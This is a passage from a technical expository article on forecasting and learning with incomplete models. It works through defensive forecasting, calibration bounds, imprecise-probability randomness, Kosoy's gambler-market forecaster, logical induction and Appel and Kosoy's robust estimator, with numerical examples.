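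2 × E[ sum of d² ] ≤ (k + C) × ln 2

The expectation is taken under any environment that the model permits. The sum is therefore finite with probability 1, and the distance tends to 0. The expected number of forecasts more than ε outside the interval is at most (k + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). Ignoring C, the bound for a 100-bit rule is about 69.3 / 0.02 ≈ 3,466 expected violations larger than 0.1 over the whole infinite sequence, and about 347,000 larger than 0.01. The bound does not determine when they occur.

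When a rule names bits with certainty, the hypothesis has no loss on those bits, so the same comparison limits the predictor's total loss there to (k + C) ln 2. Each error is at most as large as the corresponding loss, so the absolute errors have a finite sum. The slow divergence that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found does not affect this predictor.

Kusum extends the result to events over the next m bits, where the right-hand side of the bound becomes m × (k + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) × ln 2. For a 100-bit rule about the next ten bits, the bound could allow about 36,000 violations larger than 0.1, roughly ten times as many as for a rule about one bit. The reflective predictor is also calibrated, in a weighted sense, on every sequence.

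The theorem covers random rules, such as "the second bit of each pair repeats the first with probability 0.9". Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalized Solomonoff predictor learns such rules. Kusum answers this only for the reflective predictor.

### Feasible learners and actions

A sufficiently rich mixture can therefore learn computable partial rules in the limit, including rules about sequences that no computable process generates. Kosoy's convergence theorem covers more general convex sets than Kusum's intervals, but it does not give a comparable count of errors.

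None of these universal mixtures is a practical forecaster. Lattimore and colleagues note that normalizing the Solomonoff predictor makes it no harder to compute, but only because a program can at best approximate either version, without knowing how accurate the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable, but a program that approximates one still can't tell how accurate it is. A learner that can run only a few thousand hypotheses may have none that fits the free bits, so incomplete models are still useful to it.

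Hutter's AIXI agent uses a Solomonoff-style mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter describes its convergence results as much weaker than those for passive prediction. Learning a partial rule would not be enough for such an agent, because the mixture also assigns probabilities to whatever the rule leaves open, and the agent acts on those too. Suppose the agent has learned the copying rule perfectly and gives the next free bit an 80% chance of being 1. It would value a bet that pays 1 on that outcome at 0.8, even if an opponent who reads its forecasts is about to choose 0. If the copying rule is instead treated as an incomplete model, the bet's lower expectation is 0.

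## Forecasting as a betting game

A forecaster that cannot run a universal mixture needs another standard to meet. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's *Probability and Finance* (2001) sets out game-theoretic probability, which judges forecasts by whether a gambler could get rich by betting at the odds they imply.

### A game with three players

On each round, a player named Forecaster announces a price p, between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A gambler named Skeptic then buys any number s of tickets at that price, where a negative s means selling. Finally, a player named Reality picks the bit y. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round changes it by

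gain = s × (y − p)

Skeptic may never make a bet that could push the capital below zero.

Suppose Forecaster announces 0.5 on every round, but 60% of the bits are ones. If Skeptic always buys a number of tickets equal to a fifth of the current capital, each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.1 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.9. The capital is about 4.5 after 100 rounds and about 3.4 million after 1,000.

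Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecasts. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives two reasons to trust this measure. First, if the bits follow a probability distribution and Forecaster announces its true probabilities, the chance that the capital ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. A hundredfold gain is therefore at least as surprising as an event of probability 1%. Second, a theorem by Jean Ville shows that betting is as powerful as conventional statistical testing. For any event with probability below 1% under Forecaster's distribution, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies the capital more than a hundredfold whenever the event happens.

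Forecaster does not need a complete model. It names one price per round, after seeing everything so far, and never has to say what price it would have named after a different history. Reality sees the price before choosing the bit, and can follow any rule or none. Reality may also start a round by revealing side information, such as a picture whose label is the bit, and Forecaster does not have to price the picture. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the game to several quantities at once, with a price for each.

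Forecaster can also quote two prices. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2021) defines the lower price as the most Forecaster will pay for a ticket and the upper price as the least Forecaster will sell one for. With a range of 0.4 to 0.7, Forecaster buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.7. These prices are the ticket's lower and upper expectations. Skeptic can make exactly the bets whose expected gain is zero or negative under every probability in the range.

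If the range is 0 to 1, Skeptic can only buy tickets for 1 or sell them for 0, and so can never gain. In the copied-bits example, Forecaster quotes 0 and 1 on each free bit, and quotes the previous bit as both prices on each copy. If the previous bit is 1, Skeptic can sell a million tickets for 1 each without risk, because each ticket pays out at most 1. If the copy fails, the tickets pay nothing and Skeptic keeps the million.

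### A sequence that contradicts every forecast

No Forecaster who quotes single prices can pass every test on every sequence. Philip Dawid gave a simple counterexample in 1985, in which Reality looks at the price and picks

y = 1 if p < 0.5, and y = 0 otherwise.

A Skeptic who buys one ticket whenever the price is below 0.5, and sells one otherwise, gains at least 0.5 on every round. In *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk (2006) notes that the sequence looks computable and therefore perfectly predictable. If Forecaster is a program, another program can predict the sequence, but Reality could play against that program in the same way.

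Vovk describes two "cheats" that avoid the problem. One restricts Skeptic to bets that vary continuously with the price. The Skeptic who exploits Dawid's sequence switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, so prices of 0.4999 and 0.5 lead to opposite bets. Under the restriction, Skeptic must make almost the same bet at both prices. Leonid Levin used continuity in this way in 1976, and Sham Kakade and Dean Foster rediscovered the idea in 2004. The restriction is fairly mild, since Shafer and Vovk's betting strategies for the main laws of probability are all continuous, as is any computable function of a real number.

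The other change to the game lets Forecaster randomize, as Foster and Rakesh Vohra did in 1998. Forecaster announces a probability distribution over prices, Reality picks the bit, and then the price is drawn from the distribution. Reality therefore can't tell which side of 0.5 the price will fall on. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this approach from the continuous one by averaging Skeptic's bets over neighbouring prices. When the outcome is a single bit, Forecaster needs to randomize between only two prices.

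### Choosing a price that Skeptic cannot exploit

Suppose Skeptic has to reveal, before each round, the number of tickets S(p) to buy at every possible price p, and S is continuous. Forecaster can then choose the price as follows:

- If S(p) = 0 at some price, announce that price. Skeptic trades nothing and gains nothing.
- If S is positive at every price, announce 1. Skeptic's gain is S(1) × (y − 1), which is zero or negative.
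- If S is negative at every price, announce 0. Skeptic's gain is S(0) × y, which is again zero or negative.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows, whatever Reality does. This method is called defensive forecasting. Vovk credits the theorem to Akimichi Takemura.

For example, let S(p) = 3 − 5p. At a price of 0.4, Skeptic would buy one ticket and either win 0.6 or lose 0.4. At 0.8, Skeptic would sell one and either win 0.8 or lose 0.2. At 0.6, Skeptic would not trade, so Forecaster announces 0.6. If instead S(p) = 3 − p, Skeptic would buy at least two tickets at any price. Forecaster then announces 1, and Skeptic breaks even if the bit is 1 and loses 2 if it is 0.

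*Predictions as statements and decisions* extends the result to outcomes other than bits, where the forecast is a whole probability distribution. Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models forecasts entire infinite sequences.

### From bets to calibration

Defensive forecasting turns any continuous betting strategy into a forecaster, so the quality of the forecasts depends on the strategy. A common choice is a strategy that tests calibration. When forecasts are calibrated, about 30% of the bits with forecasts near 0.3 turn out to be ones, for example.

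To test this, Skeptic can divide the capital among many accounts. One account bets only when the price is near 0.3. It buys tickets worth a small share ε of its balance, and its purchases fade smoothly to nothing as the price moves away from 0.3. A matching account sells instead, and similar pairs cover the other prices. Against a defensive Forecaster, the total never exceeds its starting value. If there are 100 equal accounts, none of them can ever grow more than a hundredfold. Vovk and colleagues' argument then gives a limit on the error:

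average of (y − p) over forecasts near 0.3 ≤ ln(100) / (ε × number of such forecasts) + ε

With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 such forecasts, the average bit can exceed the average forecast by at most about 0.043. The selling account limits how far the average bit can fall below the average forecast.

Vovk and colleagues simplify this strategy by letting the stakes shrink towards zero. The result uses a kernel, a function K(p, q) that measures how similar two forecasts are:

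S(p) = sum, over past rounds i, of K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

Skeptic buys when similar past forecasts have been too low and sells when they have been too high. The corresponding forecaster is the K29 algorithm, which adapts Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

Suppose the kernel is K(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)² / 0.04) and there have been two rounds. A forecast of 0.3 preceded a 1, and a forecast of 0.6 preceded a 0. The errors are 0.7 and −0.6, so

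S(p) = 0.7 × exp(−(p − 0.3)² / 0.04) − 0.6 × exp(−(p − 0.6)² / 0.04)

The two terms cancel at p ≈ 0.46, which is the next forecast. A computer can find such a point by repeated halving.

To see why this works over many rounds, multiply the errors of every pair of rounds by each other and by the kernel, and let V be the sum, with each round also paired with itself. A new round changes V by

2 × (y − p) × S(p) + (y − p)² × K(p, p)

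Forecaster's choice of p makes the first term zero or negative, and the second is at most 1, so V is at most T after T rounds. If all the forecasts were equal, V would be the square of the total error, and the average error would be at most 1/√T, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. Vovk points out that K29 does somewhat better than the true probabilities would. K29 corrects for its past errors, including those due to a run of luck, which true probabilities do not adjust to.

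Vovk and colleagues ran K29 on 1,000 random fair bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. For the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again but paused around 0.5.

When a defensive forecaster that tests calibration at every forecast value plays against Dawid's Reality, its forecasts approach 0.5. Reality always outputs 1 after a forecast just below 0.5 and 0 after one just above. A continuous test cannot sharply separate these two kinds of forecast, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision. Randomly rounding the forecasts to a fixed grid gives calibration at each grid point. For example, if the grid points are 0.05 apart, 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.89.

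The kernel can also compare side information. For the copied bits, the side information on a copy can be the previous bit and the fact that a copy is due, with the kernel equal to zero unless two rounds have the same side information. If the forecast for the first copy of a 1 is 0.5, the error is 0.5. On the next such round, S is positive at every price, so Forecaster announces 1, as it will for every later copy of a 1, having learned this half of the rule from one example. Multicalibration uses similar tests for chosen groups of cases.

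### What passing the tests guarantees

Perdomo and Recht (2025) argue in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that the method is powerful and underappreciated. They hold that its guarantees do not assume the future will resemble the past, because the algorithm only corrects its earlier mistakes. The chosen tests cannot distinguish the bits from bits drawn at random with the announced probabilities.

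This is useful for decisions. Suppose a decision-maker always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the current forecast. One test can ensure that the total loss is close to what the forecasts implied, and another can ensure the same for every fixed action. Under the forecasts, no fixed action has a lower expected loss than the chosen ones, so none can do much better in reality. Perdomo and Recht obtain

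regret against the best fixed action ≤ 2B√(2T)

where B is the most that the bit can change the loss from any one action. If B is 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 283, or less than 0.03 a round. This holds on every sequence, provided that the bit's effect on the chosen action's loss varies continuously with the forecast. To satisfy several sets of tests at once, a forecaster can simply add their kernels.

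The method guarantees only what the tests check. If the only test compares the average forecast with the average bit, the algorithm can pass by forecasting the previous bit every time, because the sum of its forecasts stays within 1 of the number of ones. But on an alternating sequence, every forecast after the first is wrong. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on that sequence but, like Laplace's rule, misses the pattern.

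In Perdomo and Recht's most extreme example, a forecaster must name a number each round so that, in 90% of rounds, the outcome does not exceed it. The forecaster can do this without looking at the data by naming the highest possible value in 90% of rounds and the lowest in the rest. Perdomo and Recht also stress that low regret means little if the benchmark does badly.

Another problem arises when actions affect what happens. In Vovk's example, a decision-maker picks 0 or 1 on each round, and Reality then copies that choice. The loss is 1 if both pick 0, nothing if both pick 1, and 2 if they differ. The decision-maker believes that Reality always picks 0, so it always picks 0 too. Every forecast comes true, and even the regret against the best fixed action is zero, because regret takes Reality's choices as given. Always picking 1 would have brought no loss, but the decision-maker never learns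 this because it never tries 1, like the bird that has stopped trying a lever.

### Sequences that are random for a range

K29 outputs a single number on every round, even when there is no good basis for one. De Cooman and De Bock study when a range describes a sequence better than a single number does. They call a sequence random for a range if no computable strategy for betting at the range's two prices can increase a starting capital of 1 without limit while never going into debt. Several versions of this definition differ in which strategies they allow.

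Every sequence is random for the range from 0 to 1. The alternating sequence 010101… is not random for any narrower range, because a program can pick out all the ones or all the zeros in advance. In the standard versions, if a sequence is random for a range and a computable rule uses the past to select infinitely many rounds, then any amount by which the share of ones among the selected bits falls outside the range shrinks to zero as more rounds are selected. The share may never settle on a single value.

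Suppose the chance of a 1 alternates between 0.4 and 0.7. In a typical sequence, 55% of the rounds are ones, but the share is 40% or 70% among rounds chosen by a rule that selects every second one. The sequence is random for a constant range only if the range includes everything from 0.4 to 0.7. Such a range is a simplification, because a precise forecast that changes from round to round would be more informative.

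A sequence may also have no narrowest range for which it is random. De Cooman and De Bock let the chance of a 1 alternate above and below 1/2, with a gap that shrinks towards zero. The gap is 0.1 after about 770 rounds and 0.01 after about 80,000. A typical sequence from this source is random for every range that extends on both sides of 1/2, however narrow, but not for 1/2 itself, because the gap shrinks so slowly that a gambler can keep profiting from it.

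In these examples, a computable precise forecast explains the sequence. De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences have no such forecast. For any range wider than a single point, some sequence is random for that range but not for any computable forecasts whose ranges are always narrower by some fixed margin. This rules out computable precise forecasts, whose ranges have no width. The proof, which builds on an idea of Vovk's, goes through all such computable forecasters and returns to each one infinitely often. Each time, it sets the chance of a 1 near an end of the range that the forecaster's narrower range does not reach, so a gambler can exploit the difference repeatedly.

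*Randomness and imprecision* (2023) shows that betting and statistical tests lead to essentially the same notion of randomness for probability ranges, as they do for exact probabilities. It also connects this notion to Levin's definition of randomness relative to a class of measures, which is similar to an incomplete model.

The theorem needs the restriction to computable forecasts. The chances in De Cooman and De Bock's construction are precise, but no program can compute them. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) shows that a constant range can have exactly the same random sequences as some precise, uncomputable forecasts that change over time. Such sequences may therefore still have underlying probabilities. The theorem shows that, on some sequences, every precise forecaster that a program could run would lose without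 limit to some gambler, while a Forecaster who quoted the range would not.

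## Kosoy's market of gamblers for incomplete models

In defensive forecasting, the betting strategy determines what the forecaster learns. Kosoy builds the strategy from a list of incomplete models. Each model has its own gamblers, who expect to profit if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. A forecaster that never loses much to any of them must therefore learn to make forecasts consistent with the true models.

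The list can be infinite, as long as one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kosoy's theorem is that a single forecaster F then works for the whole list. For every model M on the list, in every environment that M permits,

distance from F(history) to (M given history) → 0, with probability 1

Here "M given history" is the regular upper bound introduced earlier. Adding the intersection of two models to the list lets the learner also use their joint implications when both are true.

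The theorem covers opponents who respond to the forecasts. F is a fixed rule that computes each forecast from the history, so an opponent who responds to the forecasts is responding to the history.

### How close a forecast is to a model

Each forecast is a probability measure on whole sequences, so the theorem needs a distance between such measures. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance:

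d(μ, ν) = max, over all tests f, of (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f])

A test is a function f that assigns a number to every sequence. Its largest absolute value and its steepness may add up to at most 1, where steepness is the greatest change in f per unit of distance between sequences. Two measures are therefore close if they give similar expected values to every quantity that varies only gradually between similar sequences. The distance from a forecast to a model is the distance from the forecast to the model's nearest member.

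This definition depends on how far apart two sequences are. For the copied bits, Kosoy measures this distance from the present. Two sequences with the same history are 1 apart if they differ at the next bit, 1/2 apart if they first differ one bit later, 1/4 apart if they first differ two bits later, and so on.

The theorem would be trivial without this rescaling at each step. If distances were always measured from the first bit, two sequences that shared a 20-bit history would be at most about a millionth apart. A forecast certain of a 1 and a forecast certain of a 0 would then be almost identical by this measure, and every forecaster would count as converging to every model.

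The rescaling also determines how much the distant future matters. A difference ten bits further ahead counts for about a thousandth as much if distances halve with each bit, and 39% as much if they shrink by a factor of 1.1 per bit. The forecaster depends on this choice, which Kosoy describes informally as setting the period over which the forecasts need to be reliable.

In the realizable setting, a Bayesian's forecasts merge with the truth in a stronger sense than convergence in Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. Merging uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to any event, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. Suppose that after n pairs of copied bits, a forecaster gives each future pair an independent 1/n chance of a mismatch. The forecaster's Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance from the copying rule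 is then at most about 0.67/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. But the forecaster always gives probability 0 to the event that all future pairs match, while the rule gives it probability 1, so the total variation distance stays at 1. Kosoy left open whether some forecaster could achieve convergence in total variation for incomplete models.

### Two gamblers and one price

In a small example, two gamblers bet on the next bit. The first holds the model "the chance of a 1 is at least 0.7", and the second holds "the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4". As before, a ticket costs the forecast price p and pays 1 if the bit is 1. The number of tickets each gambler trades equals the amount by which p violates its model. The first buys 0.7 − p tickets when p is below 0.7, and the second sells p − 0.4 tickets when p is above 0.4.

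The forecaster chooses the price at which the orders cancel:

0.7 − p = p − 0.4, so p = 0.55

At this price, the first gambler buys 0.15 tickets and the second sells 0.15. Suppose 75% of the bits are ones. The seller then loses an average of 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.03 a round, so a budget of 1 lasts about 33 rounds. The actual number of rounds can vary considerably, since the standard deviation of the total loss over 33 rounds is about 0.37. Once the seller runs out of money, the forecaster has to satisfy only the buyer, who stops buying at 0.7. The price therefore moves to 0.7 or higher, which is consistent with the true model. Bringing the price close to 0.75 would require narrower models on the list, such as "at least 0.74" and "at most 0.76".

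If 60% of the bits are ones, neither model is true. The seller loses 0.0075 a round on average and runs out of money after about 133 rounds. The price then rises from 0.55 to at least 0.7, which is further from the true frequency, and no gambler is left who would sell at that price.

### Bets on whole sequences

In Kosoy's general construction, a bet β assigns a payment to each sequence x, and the payment may also depend continuously on the forecast μ. The forecaster charges the bet's expected value under the forecast:

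payoff(μ, x) = β(μ, x) − E_μ[β]

The bet is therefore fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. A bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1 reduces to the ticket above, with a payoff of 1 − p or −p. Other bets can concern events far in the future, such as whether the next hundred pairs all match. A gambler is a rule for choosing a bet based on the past observations and forecasts.

For a single bit, the forecaster looked for a price at which the number of tickets changed sign. For many possible outcomes, Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem by Kakutani, Glicksberg and Fan. Each forecast μ has an associated set, which contains every distribution that puts all its weight on the outcomes for which β pays most. By the theorem, some forecast belongs to its own set. Under that forecast, the expected payment equals the largest possible payment. The gambler pays this amount in advance and so can never come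 out ahead.

For example, suppose there are three outcomes with forecast probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, and the gambler buys 0.7 − p₀ tickets on the first, 0.5 − p₁ on the second and −p₂ on the third. The forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0) is a fixed point. At these prices the gambler holds 0.1 tickets on each of the first two outcomes and none on the third, so the tickets cost 0.1 in total. They pay 0.1 if either of the first two outcomes occurs, and nothing if the third does. The gambler therefore breaks even or loses 0.1.

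### Budgets and weights

To handle many gamblers, the forecaster adds their bets together and finds a fixed point for the sum. This prevents the group from making a net profit, but one gambler could still win without limit if another lost without limit. Kosoy therefore caps each gambler's losses.

A capped copy with budget b makes the same bets as the original as long as no outcome could take the original's total to −b or below. When a bet first breaks this condition, the copy shrinks it enough to stay within the budget and then never bets again, even if it wins that bet. For example, with a budget of 1, a copy that has lost 0.6 halves a bet that could lose 0.8 and then stops betting.

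No single budget suits every gambler, because a good strategy might lose 5 before it starts to win. Kosoy runs copies with budgets 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the bets of the copy with budget b by 1/b³. Together the copies can lose at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

If the original never falls more than 5 behind, every copy with a budget above 5 matches it forever. So if the original's winnings grow without limit, the combination's do too.

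The two-gambler market simplified this rule by giving the seller a single budget. In Kosoy's version, the seller's copies retire one at a time. The copy with budget 1 makes about 83% of the seller's trades. If the two gamblers have equal weight, the price rises from 0.55 to about 0.66 when this copy retires. It rises to about 0.68 when the copy with budget 2 retires, then approaches 0.7 in ever smaller steps.

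A second set of weights combines the different gamblers. The kth gambler's bets are multiplied by 1/k², and it joins only once the market has run long enough, so the forecaster handles finitely many gamblers at a time. Together, the gamblers can lose at most (π²/6)² ≈ 2.7. Since the group never makes a net profit, no gambler's weighted winnings can exceed this amount. Before the 1/k² weighting, the first gambler's combined copies can therefore win at most about 2.7, and the tenth gambler's at most about 271.

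Kosoy calls a forecaster dominant over a gambler if, on every sequence, the gambler's winnings stay bounded whenever its possible losses are bounded. For any countable list of gamblers, the construction gives a forecaster that dominates all of them. This holds whatever the environment does, because it requires no assumption about probabilities.

### Gamblers that test a model

Suppose the model of the faulty sensor gives each of three readings a probability of at least 0.1, but the forecast gives the first reading only 0.05. A gambler can buy tickets on that reading for 0.05 each, and each ticket is worth at least 0.1 on average in every environment the model permits.

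Such a bet exists whenever a forecast lies outside a model that is a closed convex set. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, a flat surface separates the forecast from the model, so some quantity f has a higher expected value under every member of the model than under the forecast, and the gambler bets on f.

This step requires the hypothesis to be convex. Suppose a hypothesis allowed the chance of a 1 to be 0.2 or 0.8 but nothing in between, and the forecast was 0.5. Buying tickets would lose money on average if the chance was 0.2, and selling them would lose money on average if it was 0.8. Bets on the next bit can push the forecast into the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the convex hull of the hypothesis, but can't force it to be one of the two allowed values.

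Kosoy gives each gambler a tolerance ε. If r is the distance from the forecast to the model, the gambler does nothing when r is at most ε. Otherwise, it makes a bet of size at most r − ε, with

expected profit ≥ ½ × (r − ε) × r

in every environment that the model permits. A further theorem ensures that the gambler can choose its bets so that they vary continuously with the forecast, as the fixed-point argument requires.

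With a tolerance of ε, a gambler's expected profit is always at least ε/2 times the size of the bet. The gamblers in the two-gambler market had no tolerance, so if the true chance was exactly 0.7 and the price was 0.699, the buyer's expected profit would be only a thousandth of a unit per ticket, and luck could easily outweigh it. Each model gets one gambler for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the list of gamblers is still countable.

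Bets on distant events cause another problem. A gambler who bets every round on something a thousand rounds ahead will have a thousand bets open at once. Even if each is a good bet, their combined possible loss could exceed the gambler's budget. Kosoy's gamblers therefore wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled, and make a new bet only if the best and worst possible totals from the earlier ones differ by at most 1. Since no bet has a size above 2, this difference never exceeds 5, even after they add a new bet.

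### Why the forecasts converge

Suppose a model is true. A bet's stake is the gap between its best and worst payoffs. If we divide the bets of one of the model's gamblers into blocks with roughly equal total stakes, the expected profit from each block is at least some fixed amount c, so the total expected profit after k blocks is at least ck.

Losses from bad luck grow more slowly than this. Using the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded random steps, Kosoy shows that with probability 1 the actual profit eventually stays above ck − k^(3/4). If the gambler completed infinitely many blocks, its winnings would therefore grow without bound. The same argument shows that, with probability 1, its losses stay bounded. Because the forecaster is dominant, bounded losses imply bounded winnings, so the gambler's stakes over all time must have a finite sum.

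Because the later stakes add up to so little, the earlier bets eventually become nearly settled and stay that way. From then on, the gambler bets without waiting whenever the forecast is more than ε from the model. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the forecast is at least 0.3 away infinitely often. Each time, the expected profit is at least ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03. A bet's expected profit cannot exceed its stake, so the stakes would have an infinite sum. But their sum is finite, so the distance must eventually stay below 0.3. The same reasoning works for any number above ε, and applying it to gamblers with smaller and smaller ε shows that the distance tends to 0.

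### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed for uncertainty about mathematics. A person who knows the definition of π may still be unsure whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this doubt, because anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of everything that follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities over time.

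Kosoy cites a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). The probabilities are prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover gradually settles more statements. At each stage, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of assigning truth and falsehood that fits what the prover has established so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all stages, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose trades are computable in polynomial time can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable market can meet this criterion.

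Many of the market's properties hold because a trader could exploit any failure of them. For example, the price of each statement must converge. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without knowing whether the statement was true. Similarly, if nothing can efficiently predict the later digits of π, the market learns to give a probability of about 10% to each of them being a 7.

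Kosoy's gamblers correspond to the traders in logical induction, and the forecaster corresponds to the market. The settled facts are observations, which may be random, whereas in logical induction they are the output of a theorem prover, which is fixed in advance. The forecasts are full probability measures on infinite sequences. Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster exists but does not consider how much computation it needs, while logical induction comes with an explicit algorithm. MIRI described Kosoy's formalism as cleaner, and as evidence that the method was useful outside logic.

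Kosoy's original idea was to put such a market inside an agent. In the post *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction markets*, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes expected utility under the market's current probabilities. Like AIXI, such an agent would still act on its probabilities for anything the true partial rules don't determine.

### Computing the forecast

Neither theory guarantees that learning is fast. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and uses resources inefficiently, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Kosoy's theorem gives no convergence rate. For a gambler with a tolerance of 0.1, the estimates in its proof don't guarantee that the expected profit outweighs bad luck until after about 2.6 million blocks of bets. Sharper estimates would reduce this number, but the proof doesn't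 require them because it uses only the limit.

The market's forecast may also be hard to compute, even with a modest number of simple gamblers, because it requires finding a fixed point every round. Kosoy noted that this is often as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which includes finding an equilibrium in a game and for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Bayesian updating, by comparison, is easy with a modest number of hypotheses that are easy to compute.

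Kosoy suggested avoiding this difficulty by restricting how the gamblers bet. Suppose each gambler has a smooth convex function g that measures how badly a forecast violates its model, and always bets in the direction that reduces g fastest. The payoff if outcome x occurs is then the rate at which g falls as the forecast moves towards certainty in x. At the lowest point of g, no such movement reduces it, so no outcome gives the gambler a profit. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the forecaster can add up all the gamblers' functions and minimize the total, using efficient algorithms for convex minimization.

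The two gamblers from the earlier market are of this kind. Their combined function is

g(p) = ½ × max(0.7 − p, 0)² + ½ × max(p − 0.4, 0)²

which has its minimum at 0.55, the price at which their orders cancelled.

Kosoy offered this as an informal proposal and left some problems unsolved. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is not smooth, so one would have to smooth it or allow several bets wherever it has a corner. A computer would also have to cut off the infinite sequences at some length. Even then, a forecast for the next 20 bits consists of about a million probabilities, unless it can be represented more compactly.

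### A market with a finite-time bound

Appel and Kosoy developed a market for a more restricted problem and proved how quickly it learns. Their Robust Universal Estimator predicts one observation at a time from a finite list of models. It measures error with the Hellinger distance:

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − sum, over all outcomes o, of √(μ(o) × ν(o))

The square of this distance from a forecast to a convex set is a convex function of the forecast, and it is smooth as long as the forecast gives every outcome some probability. Each model has a bettor with a share of the market's wealth. Leaving aside two extra bettors, the forecast is the distribution that minimizes the wealth-weighted average of the squared distances to the models. After outcome o occurs, each bettor's wealth changes as follows:

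new wealth = old wealth × (√(q(o) / p(o)) + D²)

Here p is the forecast, q is the nearest distribution in the bettor's model, and D is the distance between them. Because p minimizes the average squared distance, total wealth stays the same whichever outcome occurs.

If the two bettors' models are "at least 0.7" and "at most 0.4", and each bettor has half of the wealth, the forecast is again about 0.55. If the outcome is 1, the first bettor's share rises to 0.57 and the second's falls to 0.43. If it is 0, the shares become 0.42 and 0.58. The estimator needs no separate budget rule because a bettor can never lose more than it has. As a bettor loses wealth, its influence on the forecast shrinks.

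For a list of N models, the sum over all rounds of the squared distances to any true model satisfies

sum of D² ≤ ln(2N / δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

With 100 models and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 9.9, so the forecast can be more than 0.1 away from a true model in Hellinger distance in at most 990 rounds, however long the process lasts. A forecast of 0.55 is slightly more than 0.1 away from a model that requires at least 0.7. Appel and Kosoy note that the bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating with complete models.

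The proof tracks the wealth of the true model's bettor. This bettor starts with a share of 1/(2N) of the total wealth and can never own more than the total, so the logarithm of its share can rise by at most ln(2N). Because the model is true, this logarithm tends to rise by at least D² each round. Allowing for a run of bad luck with probability δ adds ln(1/δ) to the bound.

One of the extra bettors always backs the uniform distribution. It starts with a tiny share, which is enough to stop the forecast from giving any outcome probability zero. The other is a pessimist, which profits when the estimator overestimates the reward. Suppose a true model says only that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action really earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 satisfies the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it, but the pessimist does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total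 overestimate over T rounds is at most

√T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))), with probability at least 1 − δ

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 470, or 0.047 per round. Appel and Kosoy use both guarantees when they choose actions.

The estimator can also handle infinitely many models if every one of them is close to some model in a finite selection. Appel and Kosoy enlarge each model in the selection to include every distribution within a small distance of it. If the true model is close to one in the selection, the enlarged version of that one is also true. A slightly wrong model can be made true this way only if it is allowed to be incomplete, because enlarging it makes it less specific.

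The estimator has a finite-time bound, but it covers fewer kinds of hypothesis than the 2017 theorem. For each action, a model must allow the same set of distributions every round, whatever has happened before. The copying rule fits this format if each pair of bits counts as one observation, with 01 and 10 ruled out. It does not fit if each bit is a separate observation, because the allowed value of a copy then depends on the previous bit. The estimator is computable when there are finitely many models and outcomes, but Appel and Kosoy do not analyze how efficient their methods are.

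## Incomplete models of environments: worked examples

When the learner acts, a model has to describe how outcomes depend on its actions. Appel and Kosoy define an incomplete model M for this case as a function that assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. An environment is consistent with M if, for every history h and every action a,

distribution of the next outcome, given h and a, belongs to M(a)

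The environment may pick a different member of the set each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent on a choice between two options. On each round, the first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent doesn't know how the environment sets these probabilities. The maximin choice is the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Even if the first option had paid off on 70 of its last 100 trials and the second on 40, the agent would still choose the second, because past results don't narrow these ranges. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two ranges would also start with the second option, but one whose prior favored 0.7 for the first option and 0.4 for the second would start with the first.

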